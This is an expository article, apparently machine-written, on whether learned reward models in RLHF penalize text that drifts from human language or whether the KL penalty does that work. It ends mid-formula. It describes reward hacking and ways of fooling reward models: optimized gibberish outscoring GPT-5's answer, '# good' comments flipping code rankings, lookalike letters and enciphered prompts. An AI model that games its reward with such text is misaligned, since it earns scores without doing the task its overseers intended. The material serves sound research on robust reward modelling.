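# Whether learned reward models penalize text that drifts away from human-like language

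## What a reward model learns from, and what counts as drift

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to reflect how much a person would like the answer. Developers fit the network to a record of human choices between texts, and then train a language model to write answers that earn high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as an important tool for deploying current machine learning systems. Almost all the texts in the record are fluent, but training can push a language model towards text of any kind, including text that nobody would write. The question is whether the reward model gives such text low scores, and so keeps the language model close to human language by itself, or whether something else keeps it there.

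A reward model can score gibberish above a coherent answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave one reward model two answers to a question about the worst thing in a graduate student's life. The answer written by OpenAI's GPT-5 scored +28.75. The other scored +36.50, although it opened with scraps of English and computer code and then repeated the Czech word *všechno* ("everything") between quotation marks. The reward model held first place on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had trained it on 26 million pairs of answers. But Zhang and colleagues found the string through a long search for high scores, and most nonsense scores far lower.

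### From human choices to a score

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model, which has already learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The developer replaces the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with a layer that outputs a single number, the score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) filled the new layer with random values and kept the rest of the network, because scoring text requires an understanding of language. The network therefore starts with some knowledge of what ordinary text looks like, but the next stage determines whether the score uses it.

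That stage needs human choices. Ziegler and colleagues paid labelers to pick the best of four possible continuations of a passage. About 5,000 such choices were enough for stylistic tasks, such as continuing a story cheerfully; for summaries the team used 60,000. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the data are noisy even when every answer makes sense.

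The network then learns from the pairs under a rule that goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry:

loss(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the labeler preferred, y₂ is the answer the labeler rejected, and r(x, y) is the score the network gives to answer y. E stands for the average over all pairs in the dataset. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the two scores into the network's estimated probability that a person would choose y₁. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss.

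Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set theirs so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero. The gap between two scores, however, converts exactly into predicted odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring text. Liu and colleagues trained their reward models with this loss alone, so the 7.75-point gap between the Czech string and GPT-5's answer amounts to a prediction, at odds of more than 2,000 to 1, that a person would choose the string.

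Even 26 million comparisons can leave room for such an error because y₁ and y₂ usually both come from a language model that already writes well, though the formula doesn't require this. Ziegler and colleagues drew all four continuations from the same model, and the contractors at OpenAI also ranked model outputs. Lambert calls it an important working assumption that the best comparisons use answers from the model being trained or its close relatives, because each model has its own patterns. The two answers can be very similar in content, and both may be wrong, since the winner only has to be better than the loser. A labeler chooses between a clear explanation and a slightly clearer one, or between a right sum and a wrong one. Labelers almost never have to choose between an English paragraph and a page of code fragments, so the loss doesn't determine the score of that page.

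In one partial exception, Ziegler and colleagues kept sending new summaries to the labelers while the language model was training, and refitted the reward model 19 times. If the language model had begun to write nonsense, the labelers would have seen it.

### From the score to a trained policy

The policy is the language model being trained. It starts as a copy of the reference model, which stays fixed. At each step the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ziegler and colleagues used two million answers in this way. Labelers could never have judged that many, which is why a reward model is needed, but as training continues the reward model has to score texts that look less and less like the ones the labelers saw.

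Most developers therefore do not train on the score alone. They subtract a penalty from it:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

R is the reward the policy trains on, π(y | x) is the probability of answer y under the policy, ρ(y | x) is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If an answer is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. If the policy writes, with near certainty, a string of 100 tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the reference model, the logarithm is about 1,150 and the answer loses about 115 points.

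The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still used this KL penalty in 2026. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score while real quality falls.

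Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for several purposes. It keeps some variety in the policy's answers and keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are valid. It was also part of the task definition in their style experiments, where they asked labelers to judge style and relied on the penalty for "coherence and topicality". In that experiment, at least, they did not count on the reward model to keep the text coherent. But the penalty measures distance from the reference model, not from human language, so it tracks drift from human language only to the extent that the reference model writes as people do.

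### Kinds of change that go by the name of drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as new linguistic behaviour that is non-standard or ungrammatical, and occasionally illegible to human readers. That term and looser ones, such as "nonsense" or "going off the rails", cover several changes that a human reader would treat quite differently.

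Gibberish is text that a reader would recognise as meaningless. It can fill a whole answer, as in the Czech example, or appear only briefly. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes short bursts of seemingly random tokens, in one case a stray Tibetan one, that interrupt a model's written reasoning, after which the reasoning recovers. The report distinguishes these bursts from repetition, where a model writes one token or phrase over and over. Sullivan and Koller mention models that learned to repeat a single token because a sentiment classifier rewarded it. They exclude such cases from their own study as reward hacking, where a model earns the score without doing what the score is meant to measure. A human reader would immediately mark down both gibberish and repetition.

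Mixing languages is a less clear case of drift. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model trained to reason with a reward for correct results, switched between English and Chinese as it reasoned. Sullivan and Koller are unsure how far this counts as drift, since bilingual people also switch languages in conversation. Readers who know only one of the languages would mind the switching, though bilingual readers might not.

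Some drifted prose is odd but readable. Users of Anthropic's Claude models call this style "Claudish", and Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which in plain English would be "Only owners can merge". In a subtler form of drift, the grammar stays normal but the words shift in what they refer to. In their experiments, one small model working on a school arithmetic problem confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. A labeler who also saw the plain version would probably prefer it, but only mildly, and a labeler in a hurry could miss a shift of meaning altogether.

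Some failures involve no strange language. Lambert's examples of training gone wrong include repeated text, switches of language and an excess of special characters, but also mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in a wildly incorrect answer. A reader who checks the answer will mark it down, but the sentences are still the kind that people write, so a reward model that misses the mistake has failed to catch a wrong answer rather than unnatural text.

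Collapse is a different problem, in which the policy loses variety and gives nearly all its probability to a few texts, which may be excellent. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that no measure of one output at a time can reveal this, because every collapsed output is good on whatever the measure covers. A labeler who reads a single answer would have no reason to object, and a reward model cannot detect the loss because its input is a single answer. The KL penalty does not reliably prevent collapse. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that if a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, the best policy under KL-penalized training would still choose one of them nearly all the time.

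Whether collapse counts as drift depends on how drift is measured. Sullivan and Koller's formal definition is also a KL divergence, but it runs from human language to the model, whereas the penalty runs from the policy to the reference model. Suppose people and the reference model use two synonyms equally often, but the policy uses one of them 99% of the time. The policy has then drifted by 1.6 nats on Sullivan and Koller's measure, and this figure grows without limit as the other word disappears. The KL divergence in the penalty is 0.64 nats and can't exceed 0.69 in this example. Nobody can compute the probabilities of human language that Sullivan and Koller's measure requires for real text, as they acknowledge, so experimenters use substitutes such as whether another model can follow the text.

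Gibberish, repetition, mixed languages and odd prose are the relevant cases for whether reward models penalise unnatural text. Collapse and fluent error also matter in training, but a policy can have both problems and still produce human-like text.

### Three explanations, and two questions about scores

Chatbots trained with RLHF mostly write readable prose, and there are three explanations for this. The first is that people prefer fluent text, so a reward model trained on their choices gives unnatural text low scores, and training steers the policy away from it. The second is that the reward model's scores for unnatural text are unreliable, and the policy stays readable because the KL penalty reduces its reward when it moves away from a readable reference model. The third is that the policy is fluent when training begins, learns from answers it writes itself, and changes too little to stop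 being fluent. All three could be partly right. Their predictions differ when a developer sets β to zero, because this removes the only safeguard in the second explanation and leaves those in the other two in place.

Evidence about how a reward model scores alien text is easy to misread, because it can concern either typical alien text, produced by stringing tokens together without regard to the score, or the alien text that scores highest. The reward model in the opening example scored typical alien text below GPT-5's answers and optimized alien text above them. Zhang and colleagues found that strings of random tokens averaged −3.42, against +17.48 for GPT-5's answers, and that no random string beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. The strings they found by optimization averaged +33.64 and +43.78 in two versions of the experiment.

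Low scores for typical nonsense discourage a policy from drifting towards it during training, because the first steps in that direction lower its reward. High scores for rare nonsense are a danger only if the policy can reach it, and it may have to pass through a lot of low-scoring text to get there. But reinforcement learning makes the policy's best-scoring answers more probable, so an average over random strings is weak evidence of where a long run without a penalty might end.

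For answers one token long, both questions can be settled by scoring every possible answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. The vocabularies held roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, pieces of code, emoji and characters from many scripts. One of the smaller models scored words such as "love", "felicity" and "wonder" highest and slurs and words for violent crimes lowest, with less meaningful tokens in between. The models also tended to overvalue frequent tokens, a bias that should favour ordinary words over rare symbols.

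That mildly supports the account that credits the reward model, but it concerns only single tokens. Zhang and colleagues used random strings of 2,048 tokens, and the number of possible strings of that length has more than 10,000 digits. No one can rank them all, and which ones are sampled in training depends on where the policy starts and how far it moves.

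## The case that reward models mark down unnatural text

A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, which could hardly have learned to predict text without internal features that separate a sentence from a jumble of words. Developers then use those features to fit a score to the choices of labelers, who like clear answers. Labelers rarely see nonsense, but they do compare clearer paragraphs with less clear ones, and a score that falls as ordinary answers become less clear should fall further for text worse than anything in the data. If so, training would push a drifting policy back towards readable text even without a KL penalty.

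### How a weak preference could become a large penalty

The last layer of a reward model computes the score as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is a list of a few thousand numbers that the rest of the network produces from the prompt and the answer, and w holds one weight for each. Suppose some combination of these numbers tracks clarity, and labelers pick the clearer of two answers 60% of the time when the two differ by one unit. Training then produces weights under which each unit of clarity adds log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, to the score. If a page of gibberish is 40 units less clear than an ordinary answer, it scores about 16 points lower, and the predicted odds that a person would choose the ordinary answer are roughly 11 million to 1. So the model can penalize gibberish heavily even if labelers only weakly prefer clarity and never see gibberish, provided that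 the linear relationship holds that far.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining affects a reward model's scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and traces differences in their scores to the log probabilities that the pretrained models give to words. The gap between two language models' log probabilities can serve as a reward score, and it showed the same biases as the trained reward models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models and controlled the source and quantity of the preference data. The paper is about values, not fluency, but it suggests that preference training leaves part of the pretrained model's ranking of text in place.

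People also seem to prefer natural text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews earlier findings that preference data favour familiar text, a tendency known as typicality bias, and that language models acting as judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Both tendencies would probably count against gibberish, which is highly unfamiliar and unpredictable.

A reward model may even exaggerate such a tendency. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measures how closely a feature of an answer correlates with human choices and with a reward model's choices, and warns that a model can turn a slight regularity in the data into a much stronger preference. That would help if the regularity were a preference for clear writing, but the paper is concerned with habits such as flattery and padding, and the arithmetic above applies equally to them. For example, if longer answers win 60%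 of the time, a very long answer can gain as many points as gibberish loses.

### Why the score may ignore what the network represents

The weak step in the argument is the move from features to score. For a single pair of answers, a training step changes the last layer's weights by

Δw = η (1 − p) [ h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂) ]

where y₁ is the preferred answer, p is the probability the model already gave to that choice, and η is the size of the step. The weights move only along the difference between the two answers. If both are equally fluent, that difference contains nothing about fluency, and the step leaves the weight on fluency where it was. Because the last layer starts out random, the weight on fluency could in this simplified picture stay small and could even have the wrong sign.

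Real training is less clear-cut because it also adjusts the rest of the network, which changes h, and because two answers are never exactly equal in fluency. The weight fluency receives depends on how much it varied in the data and how consistently the labelers' choices followed it. Still, h can contain a feature that does not affect the score, even if a different set of weights could easily extract it.

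*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports a related result about answers from policies that had hacked their reward. In InfoRM, a reward model designed to compress its internal features, these answers lay far outside the cluster formed by answers written before reinforcement learning. Ordinary answers from trained policies stayed close to that cluster. The pattern held across 15 datasets and four base models. Since hacked answers earn high scores, an answer can stand out as unusual in a reward model's features even when its score is high. InfoRM's compression may make such outliers easier to see than in a standard reward model.

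### One-word answers

The weight that reward models give fluency in practice can't be derived algebraically, so it has to be tested on unusual text. Christian and colleagues ran the most complete test, in which ten reward models scored every token in their vocabularies, though each answer was only one token long. Nine of the models came from the top twenty on the first version of the public benchmark RewardBench, and the tenth was the best two-billion-parameter model. All ten gave most tokens low scores and a few tokens much higher ones. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, a three-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.2 gave the average token −6.8 and the top token, "freedom", 3.4. Most of the lowest-scoring tokens were code fragments such as ".assertFalse", which scored −11.4.

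The team also asked for the worst thing ever. If the scores measured only how pleasant a word is, the ranking of tokens would reverse, but many tokens scored low on both questions. This is what one would expect if the models treat some tokens as poor answers to any question.

Eight of the ten models showed a bias towards frequent words for the "greatest" question. Some of that could be because positive words are common, and after the team adjusted for sentiment the bias remained in five models. It remained in eight for "worst" but in only two for "best", a near-synonym of "greatest", so it depends a good deal on the wording of the question. Christian and colleagues suspect the bias carried over from pretraining and treat it as a flaw, since the score isn't supposed to measure how common a word is. If the argument from pretraining is right, we should expect this bias to carry over.

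Other parts of the lists count against this view. An eight-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3 ranked the code fragment ".Nullable" sixth out of roughly 128,000 tokens, ahead of "happiness". A two-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma 2 scored "pathologist" at −9.25, about four points below the average token and near the bottom with slurs and words for violent crimes. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 language model of the same size ranked the tokens quite differently, and its least probable answers included archaic spellings such as "Monfieur". If the reward scores had simply preserved the language model's probabilities, these spellings should have stayed at the bottom. Preference training seems to have moved offensive words there instead.

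"Pathologist" is a strange answer to the question, but it is an ordinary human word. The score reflects both whether a text suits the prompt and whether it is language at all. One-word answers make the two hard to separate, because a single token can't be ungrammatical or incoherent the way a longer string can. The low average score that Zhang and colleagues found for random token strings is therefore better support than anything in the token lists for the view that reward models mark down unnatural text.

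### Typos, lookalike letters and misleading comments

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested longer answers with a controlled amount of damage in *reWordBench*. They started from RewardBench, which measures how often a model ranks the better of two answers higher, so guessing gives 50%. They made 28 kinds of change to the prompts and answers, chosen to preserve either the meaning or the correct ranking, and measured accuracy again. They tested ten models, seven that output a score and three that read both answers and pick one. The table gives accuracy before and after five of the changes for four of the scoring models. GRM is the Llama 3 model that ranked ".Nullable" sixth, and the two Skywork models are earlier relatives of the one that scored the Czech string above GPT-5's answer.

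| Change | GRM, 8 billion parameters | Skywork, 8 billion | InternLM2, 20 billion | Skywork, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty phrases such as "and true is true", five times, after the prompt and both answers | 90% → 87% | 92% → 85% | 89% → 87% | 85% → 79% |
| A keyboard slip in 30% of words | 90% → 82% | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 83% → 66% |
| Letters swapped for lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 51% | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 83% → 63% |
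| Prompt in a simple cipher, answers unchanged | 92% → 19% | 91% → 60% | 92% → 65% | 79% → 59% |
| "# bad" after each line of the better code, "# good" after each line of the worse | 96% → 32% | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 80% → 39% |

The lookalike letters are the clearest example of the effect of off-distribution text. The sentence looks ordinary to a reader, but its tokens are nothing like those of ordinary English, and ranking accuracy drops close to chance. With the enciphered prompt, GRM scored the worse answer higher about four times in five, so unfamiliar input can reverse a reward model's rankings as well as make them less reliable.

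These results don't show whether the damaged text scored lower than the clean text. Wu and colleagues usually made the same change to both answers, so accuracy can stay the same when both scores fall, or drop when both rise. To support the view that reward models mark down unnatural text, the results would have to show an answer full of typos scoring below its clean copy. The team also found large shifts in raw scores, including some for changes that barely affected accuracy. They count these shifts as a defect because a robust model should give equivalent texts similar scores. For a model meant to favor human-like text, though, a lower score after typos are added would be a success.

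Few people would label every line of a program "# good", and the comments don't affect what the code does. Yet those labels were enough to lift the worse program above the better one in most pairs for three of the four models. When Wu and colleagues put "# bad" after every line of both programs, the smaller Skywork model stayed at 93% and InternLM2 slipped only from 96% to 94%. For at least those two models, the word "good" mattered much more than the strangeness of the comments.

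### Fluent answers that wander

A reward model that responds to meaning as well as grammar should also give a lower score to an answer that strays from its topic. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with fluent rewrites in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They trained standard reward models on 70,000 preference pairs, starting from Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. Then they took answers that people had preferred and produced a longer version that stayed on topic, a version shortened again, and a longer version that drifted slightly off topic.

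On questions about helpfulness, the standard nine-billion-parameter model scored the on-topic version above the drifting one 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. The two-billion-parameter model did so only 39.8% of the time, so it usually scored the drifting version higher. With an extra training signal for relevance, the remedy Lu and colleagues propose, the figures rose to 64.2% and 56.4% respectively.

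These figures are evidence against the idea that a learned sense of "better" extends smoothly to worse text, since labelers surely care about relevance. But the drift was mild. In the published example, an answer about why the Kardashians are famous moves on to social media and how celebrity culture reflects collective values, and plenty of readers would not object. The drifting version is also longer, and Lu and colleagues found that the standard models were biased by length, which could have offset any penalty for irrelevance. Every rewrite was also polished English, so the result concerns relevance and gives little evidence of how the same models would score text that isn't English at all.

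### Unusual text that people do write

The evidence goes against another prediction of this view, that reward models will not mark down the ways people actually write. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) paired texts in White Mainstream English with versions in African American Language, some written by people and some machine-translated. The reward models often gave the African American Language version the lower score. Their accuracy in matching human preferences was also about 4% lower on average for texts in that dialect.

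The finding partly supports this view, since it shows that departures from standard English can lower a score. But the text that lost points was human language, spoken and written by millions of people, so the score measured closeness to a standard variety. Training a policy on such a score would discourage dialect for the same reason it would discourage gibberish.

Typicality bias can also favor text that is too predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* notes that human writing does not consist of the words a language model finds most probable, and that generated text gets worse when it becomes either too predictable or too improbable. A reward model that always scored more familiar text higher would steer a policy away from random tokens, but would also steer the policy towards prose more predictable than human writing.

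## The case that only the KL penalty keeps text natural

A reward model's training loss constrains only the scores of answers that labelers compared. The argument is that its score for gibberish therefore depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, and that a policy continually optimized for high scores will eventually produce gibberish that scores well. The KL penalty would then be the only safeguard, because it applies even to kinds of text that no labeler has judged.

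### Scores that the comparisons leave open

Let r be a reward function that fits the comparisons, and let g be any function that equals zero on every answer in the dataset. For each compared pair,

[ r(x, y₁) + g(x, y₁) ] − [ r(x, y₂) + g(x, y₂) ] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

so r + g has exactly the same loss as r. On a page of code fragments that no labeler saw, g could be +1,000 or −1,000. More comparisons shrink the set of texts on which g is free, but even 26 million pairs touch almost none of the possible texts.

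Some of this freedom is harmless. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that a term that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under a KL penalty, because it adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to that prompt. A term that favors one answer over another does change the best policy, and the data can rule it out only for answers that somebody compared.

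In a hypothetical example, labelers compare story continuations with zero to three cheerful words each, and they choose the one with an extra cheerful word 73% of the time. A reward of one point per cheerful word fits these choices very well. It also gives 24 points to the word "happy" written 24 times, which implies odds of more than a billion to one that a person would prefer this string to a story with three cheerful words. A different reward might give one point per cheerful word up to three and subtract a point for each one after that, so the same string would score −18. The two rewards have identical losses on the data but differ by 42 points on the string.

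A real network extends the features it has learned to use rather than picking between such functions at random, so a weak preference for clarity could become a heavy penalty on gibberish. But the network also extends its preference for cheerfulness from three cheerful words to 24. The string gains points for cheerfulness and loses points for being unclear, and nothing in the data guarantees that the loss is larger.

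Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze the simplest version of this problem, where the features h are fixed and only the last layer's weights w are fitted. They show that the fitted weights approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, but only in directions along which the compared answers differed. They also construct a case with four possible answers where the policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. The example shows that a well-fitted reward doesn't guarantee a good policy, but not how often this failure occurs or that the chosen answer would be gibberish. The proof also doesn't cover real reward models, which adjust their features during training.

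Their remedy is to subtract a margin for uncertainty. For a single prompt, the cautious score is

w · (h − v) − c √( (h − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (h − v) )

where v holds the features of a typical answer, c sets the degree of caution, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse well defined. Σ records how much the compared answers differed in each direction. If they typically differed by one unit in cheerfulness and by 0.01 units in fluency, an answer ten units more cheerful than usual loses 10c, while one ten units less fluent loses about 1,000c. Gibberish would pay heavily even though nobody had rated it. In the same construction where the ordinary method fails, the shortfall of this cautious policy shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate.

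The margin is hard to compute for a large neural network, and Zhu and colleagues regard the penalty that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT as another way to introduce caution. The penalty is a rough substitute because it measures how improbable a text is under the reference model rather than how poorly the comparisons cover it. The two measures should roughly agree when the compared answers come from the reference model or a closely related one.

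### How small flaws in the data take over a policy

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) shows three ways that learned rewards come to favor bad text in practice. Annotators may consistently mislabel a group of examples, a harmless feature may happen to accompany good examples, or the data may lack some kinds of examples.

They demonstrated mislabeling with Sudoku puzzles, where a rule can check every output. A small network learned to tell valid grids from invalid ones using a million examples, including 500 invalid grids labeled as valid. Those 500 were the only examples that ended in the digit 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out data, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. The team then trained a generator to complete partial grids, with the classifier's output as the reward. The reward rose above 0.8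 and about 85% of the generated grids ended in 7, but fewer than 15% were valid. A generator that only imitated the examples labeled as valid produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

Missing training examples caused similar problems. When every training grid ended in 1, the classifier wrongly accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in other digits. A generator trained with this classifier as its reward also scored above 0.8, though fewer than 10% of its grids were valid. The problem did not show up in held-out accuracy because the held-out grids also ended in 1.

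The same thing happened with real language. Pang and colleagues used Chinese-to-English translations in which expert annotators had marked errors. They trained a network to predict which words were free of errors, then used its scores to train a translation model. In the annotated data, 98.3% of the ellipses carried no error mark, and more than three quarters of the model's translations ended up containing one. In another run, the model favored the word "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the tokens but was almost always marked correct. It wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". The learned reward encouraged sentences close to the drift that a good reward model should prevent.

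The experiments used small models, with rewards based on error marks and ratings instead of choices between pairs of answers. The team presents the experiments as proof that the problem can occur, not that it always will. Larger reward models have richer features from pretraining and may be harder to mislead with a single word.

These runs also raise doubts about whether the KL penalty keeps text natural, because the team used one throughout. In the ellipsis experiment, β was 0.1. If an ellipsis has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at some point in a sentence, writing one there with certainty adds a penalty of only 0.69 points. The total reward was a sum over tokens, so an extra ellipsis could add nearly a full point.

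Repetition is harder for a KL penalty to prevent. Pang and colleagues trained another translation model on BLEURT, a metric learned from expert ratings. Among translations of long passages, those in which more than 40% of three-token sequences were repeats averaged 42.7 on the metric, slightly above the 42.3 for those with under 20%. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations in BLEURT's training data were that repetitive. Repetition increased during training even with the larger KL penalties the team tried. They point out that models trained to imitate text often give repetitive output a high probability. Where that is so, a KL penalty does little to prevent repetition, because it discourages only improbable text.

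### The best policy under the penalty

The penalty's effect on improbable text can be worked out exactly. For a single prompt x, training tries to maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ ρ)

where the average is over answers y written by the policy π, and ρ is the reference model. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its score:

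π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

If we substitute this into J, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the single best policy. For this to work, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, requires the reference model to give every text some probability and the scores to have an upper limit.

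Comparing two answers A and B to the same prompt removes Z:

π*(A | x) / π*(B | x) = [ ρ(A | x) / ρ(B | x) ] × exp( [ r(x, A) − r(x, B) ] / β )

A gap in scores converts into predicted preference odds, so the best policy's odds of writing one text rather than another equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. If people prefer text A to text B by two to one and the reference model writes both equally often, the best policy at β = 0.1 writes A 1,024 times as often as B.

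Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of new evidence. Here ρ is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the updated belief. The smaller β is, the more strongly the scores count as evidence. Fluency comes from the prior, so on this reading a reward model only has to rank the fluent answers that the reference model is likely to write, and doesn't need to score gibberish reliably.

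According to Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, researchers already often blamed incoherent output on the policy moving too far from its pretrained model, and treated closeness to that model as a recipe for quality. Their own method chooses the distribution closest to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that satisfies stated constraints, such as a requirement that every text be about sports. The method uses no model of human preferences, so any fluency in its output must come from GPT-2. Korbak and colleagues take the success of such methods as evidence that closeness to the original model, rather than reward maximization, keeps text natural.

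But keeping a policy close to the original model was not always enough. Khalifa and colleagues describe an earlier system for steering text that combined a KL penalty with several other safeguards, including reranking the outputs and stopping early. The outcome also depends heavily on the size of β, and the Bayesian interpretation gives little guidance on how to choose it, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge.

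### Collapse under a correct reward

With β at zero, the best policy assigns all its probability to the highest-scoring text, or to several texts if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because producing any lower-scoring text reduces the average score. They conclude that the objective itself is flawed for language models, which should produce a range of texts.

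This argument is about variety and doesn't show that a policy without a penalty ends in gibberish. If the reward is correct, the one surviving text is excellent. The policy ends in gibberish only if the reward model scores some gibberish above every readable answer. Korbak and colleagues cite losses of fluency as well as variety in translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks. However, many early experiments of this kind used rewards such as overlap with a reference translation, or rules written by hand, so they are weak evidence about rewards learned from human choices.

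Papers disagree about whether the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that it does, based on the premise that π* gives every possible output some probability. The premise is true, but the probability may be far too small for the output ever to appear. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that in common settings, including a small β, the best policy itself tends to be concentrated on a few outputs.

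Actual training may do worse than π*, since a neural network can't represent every distribution. Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and spreads its probability over the correct outputs much as the reference model does. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. If these were the only policies available, the concentrated one would score higher on the penalized objective whenever β was below about 0.064.

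### When an unlikely string takes over

Suppose a reward model gives a certain gibberish string 8 points and gives ordinary answers 2. Under the reference model the string has a log-probability of −240 nats, as it would if it had 20 tokens with a probability of roughly 1 in 160,000 each. Ordinary answers together have a probability close to one. Under the best policy, the odds of the string against all ordinary text are then

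exp( 6/β − 240 )

The two sides are equal when β = 6/240 = 0.025. The change around that point is abrupt:

| β | Exponent, 6/β − 240 | Odds of the string against ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −180 | about 1 to 10⁷⁸ |
| 0.026 | −9.2 | about 1 to 10,000 |
| 0.025 | 0 | even |
| 0.024 | +10 | about 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.02 | +60 | about 10²⁶ to 1 |

A developer who lowered β gradually would not see the string in the best policy's output until just before it came to dominate that output. Only the ratio of scores to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A β that is safe with one reward model may therefore be unsafe with another.

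This calculation assumes that there is only one gibberish string and that all ordinary answers have the same score. If there were 10⁵⁰ equally good gibberish strings, each as improbable as the first, their combined log-probability would be about 115 nats higher and the threshold would rise to 0.048. Variation in the scores of ordinary answers lowers the threshold, because as β falls, the best policy shifts towards the highest-scoring ones, which are harder for the gibberish string to beat.

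Developers have used coefficients both above and below 0.025. Pang and colleagues contrast their own 0.1 with the 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used in 2022 to train an assistant at Anthropic. At 0.001, a six-point reward advantage offsets 6,000 nats of improbability, enough for a string of 500 tokens as unlikely as those in the example. If a run with such a small coefficient still produces readable text, then either the reward model doesn't give such strings that advantage or training stops long before the policy reaches them. In both cases, much of the readability comes from something other than the penalty.

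### Unlimited reward at almost no distance

A larger β doesn't solve every problem with a faulty reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as the sum of true usefulness and an error. They prove that if the scores have heavy tails under the reference model, some policies can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. If the heavy tail comes from the error and usefulness has a light tail, these policies are no more useful than the reference model.

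A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The proof starts with the reference model and raises the chance of a score above t to c/t, for some constant c, without otherwise changing which texts are more likely than others. Each of these rare texts is worth more than t points, so the average rises by roughly c or more. When t is large, the KL divergence is at most about

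(c/t) log( 1 / P(U > t) )

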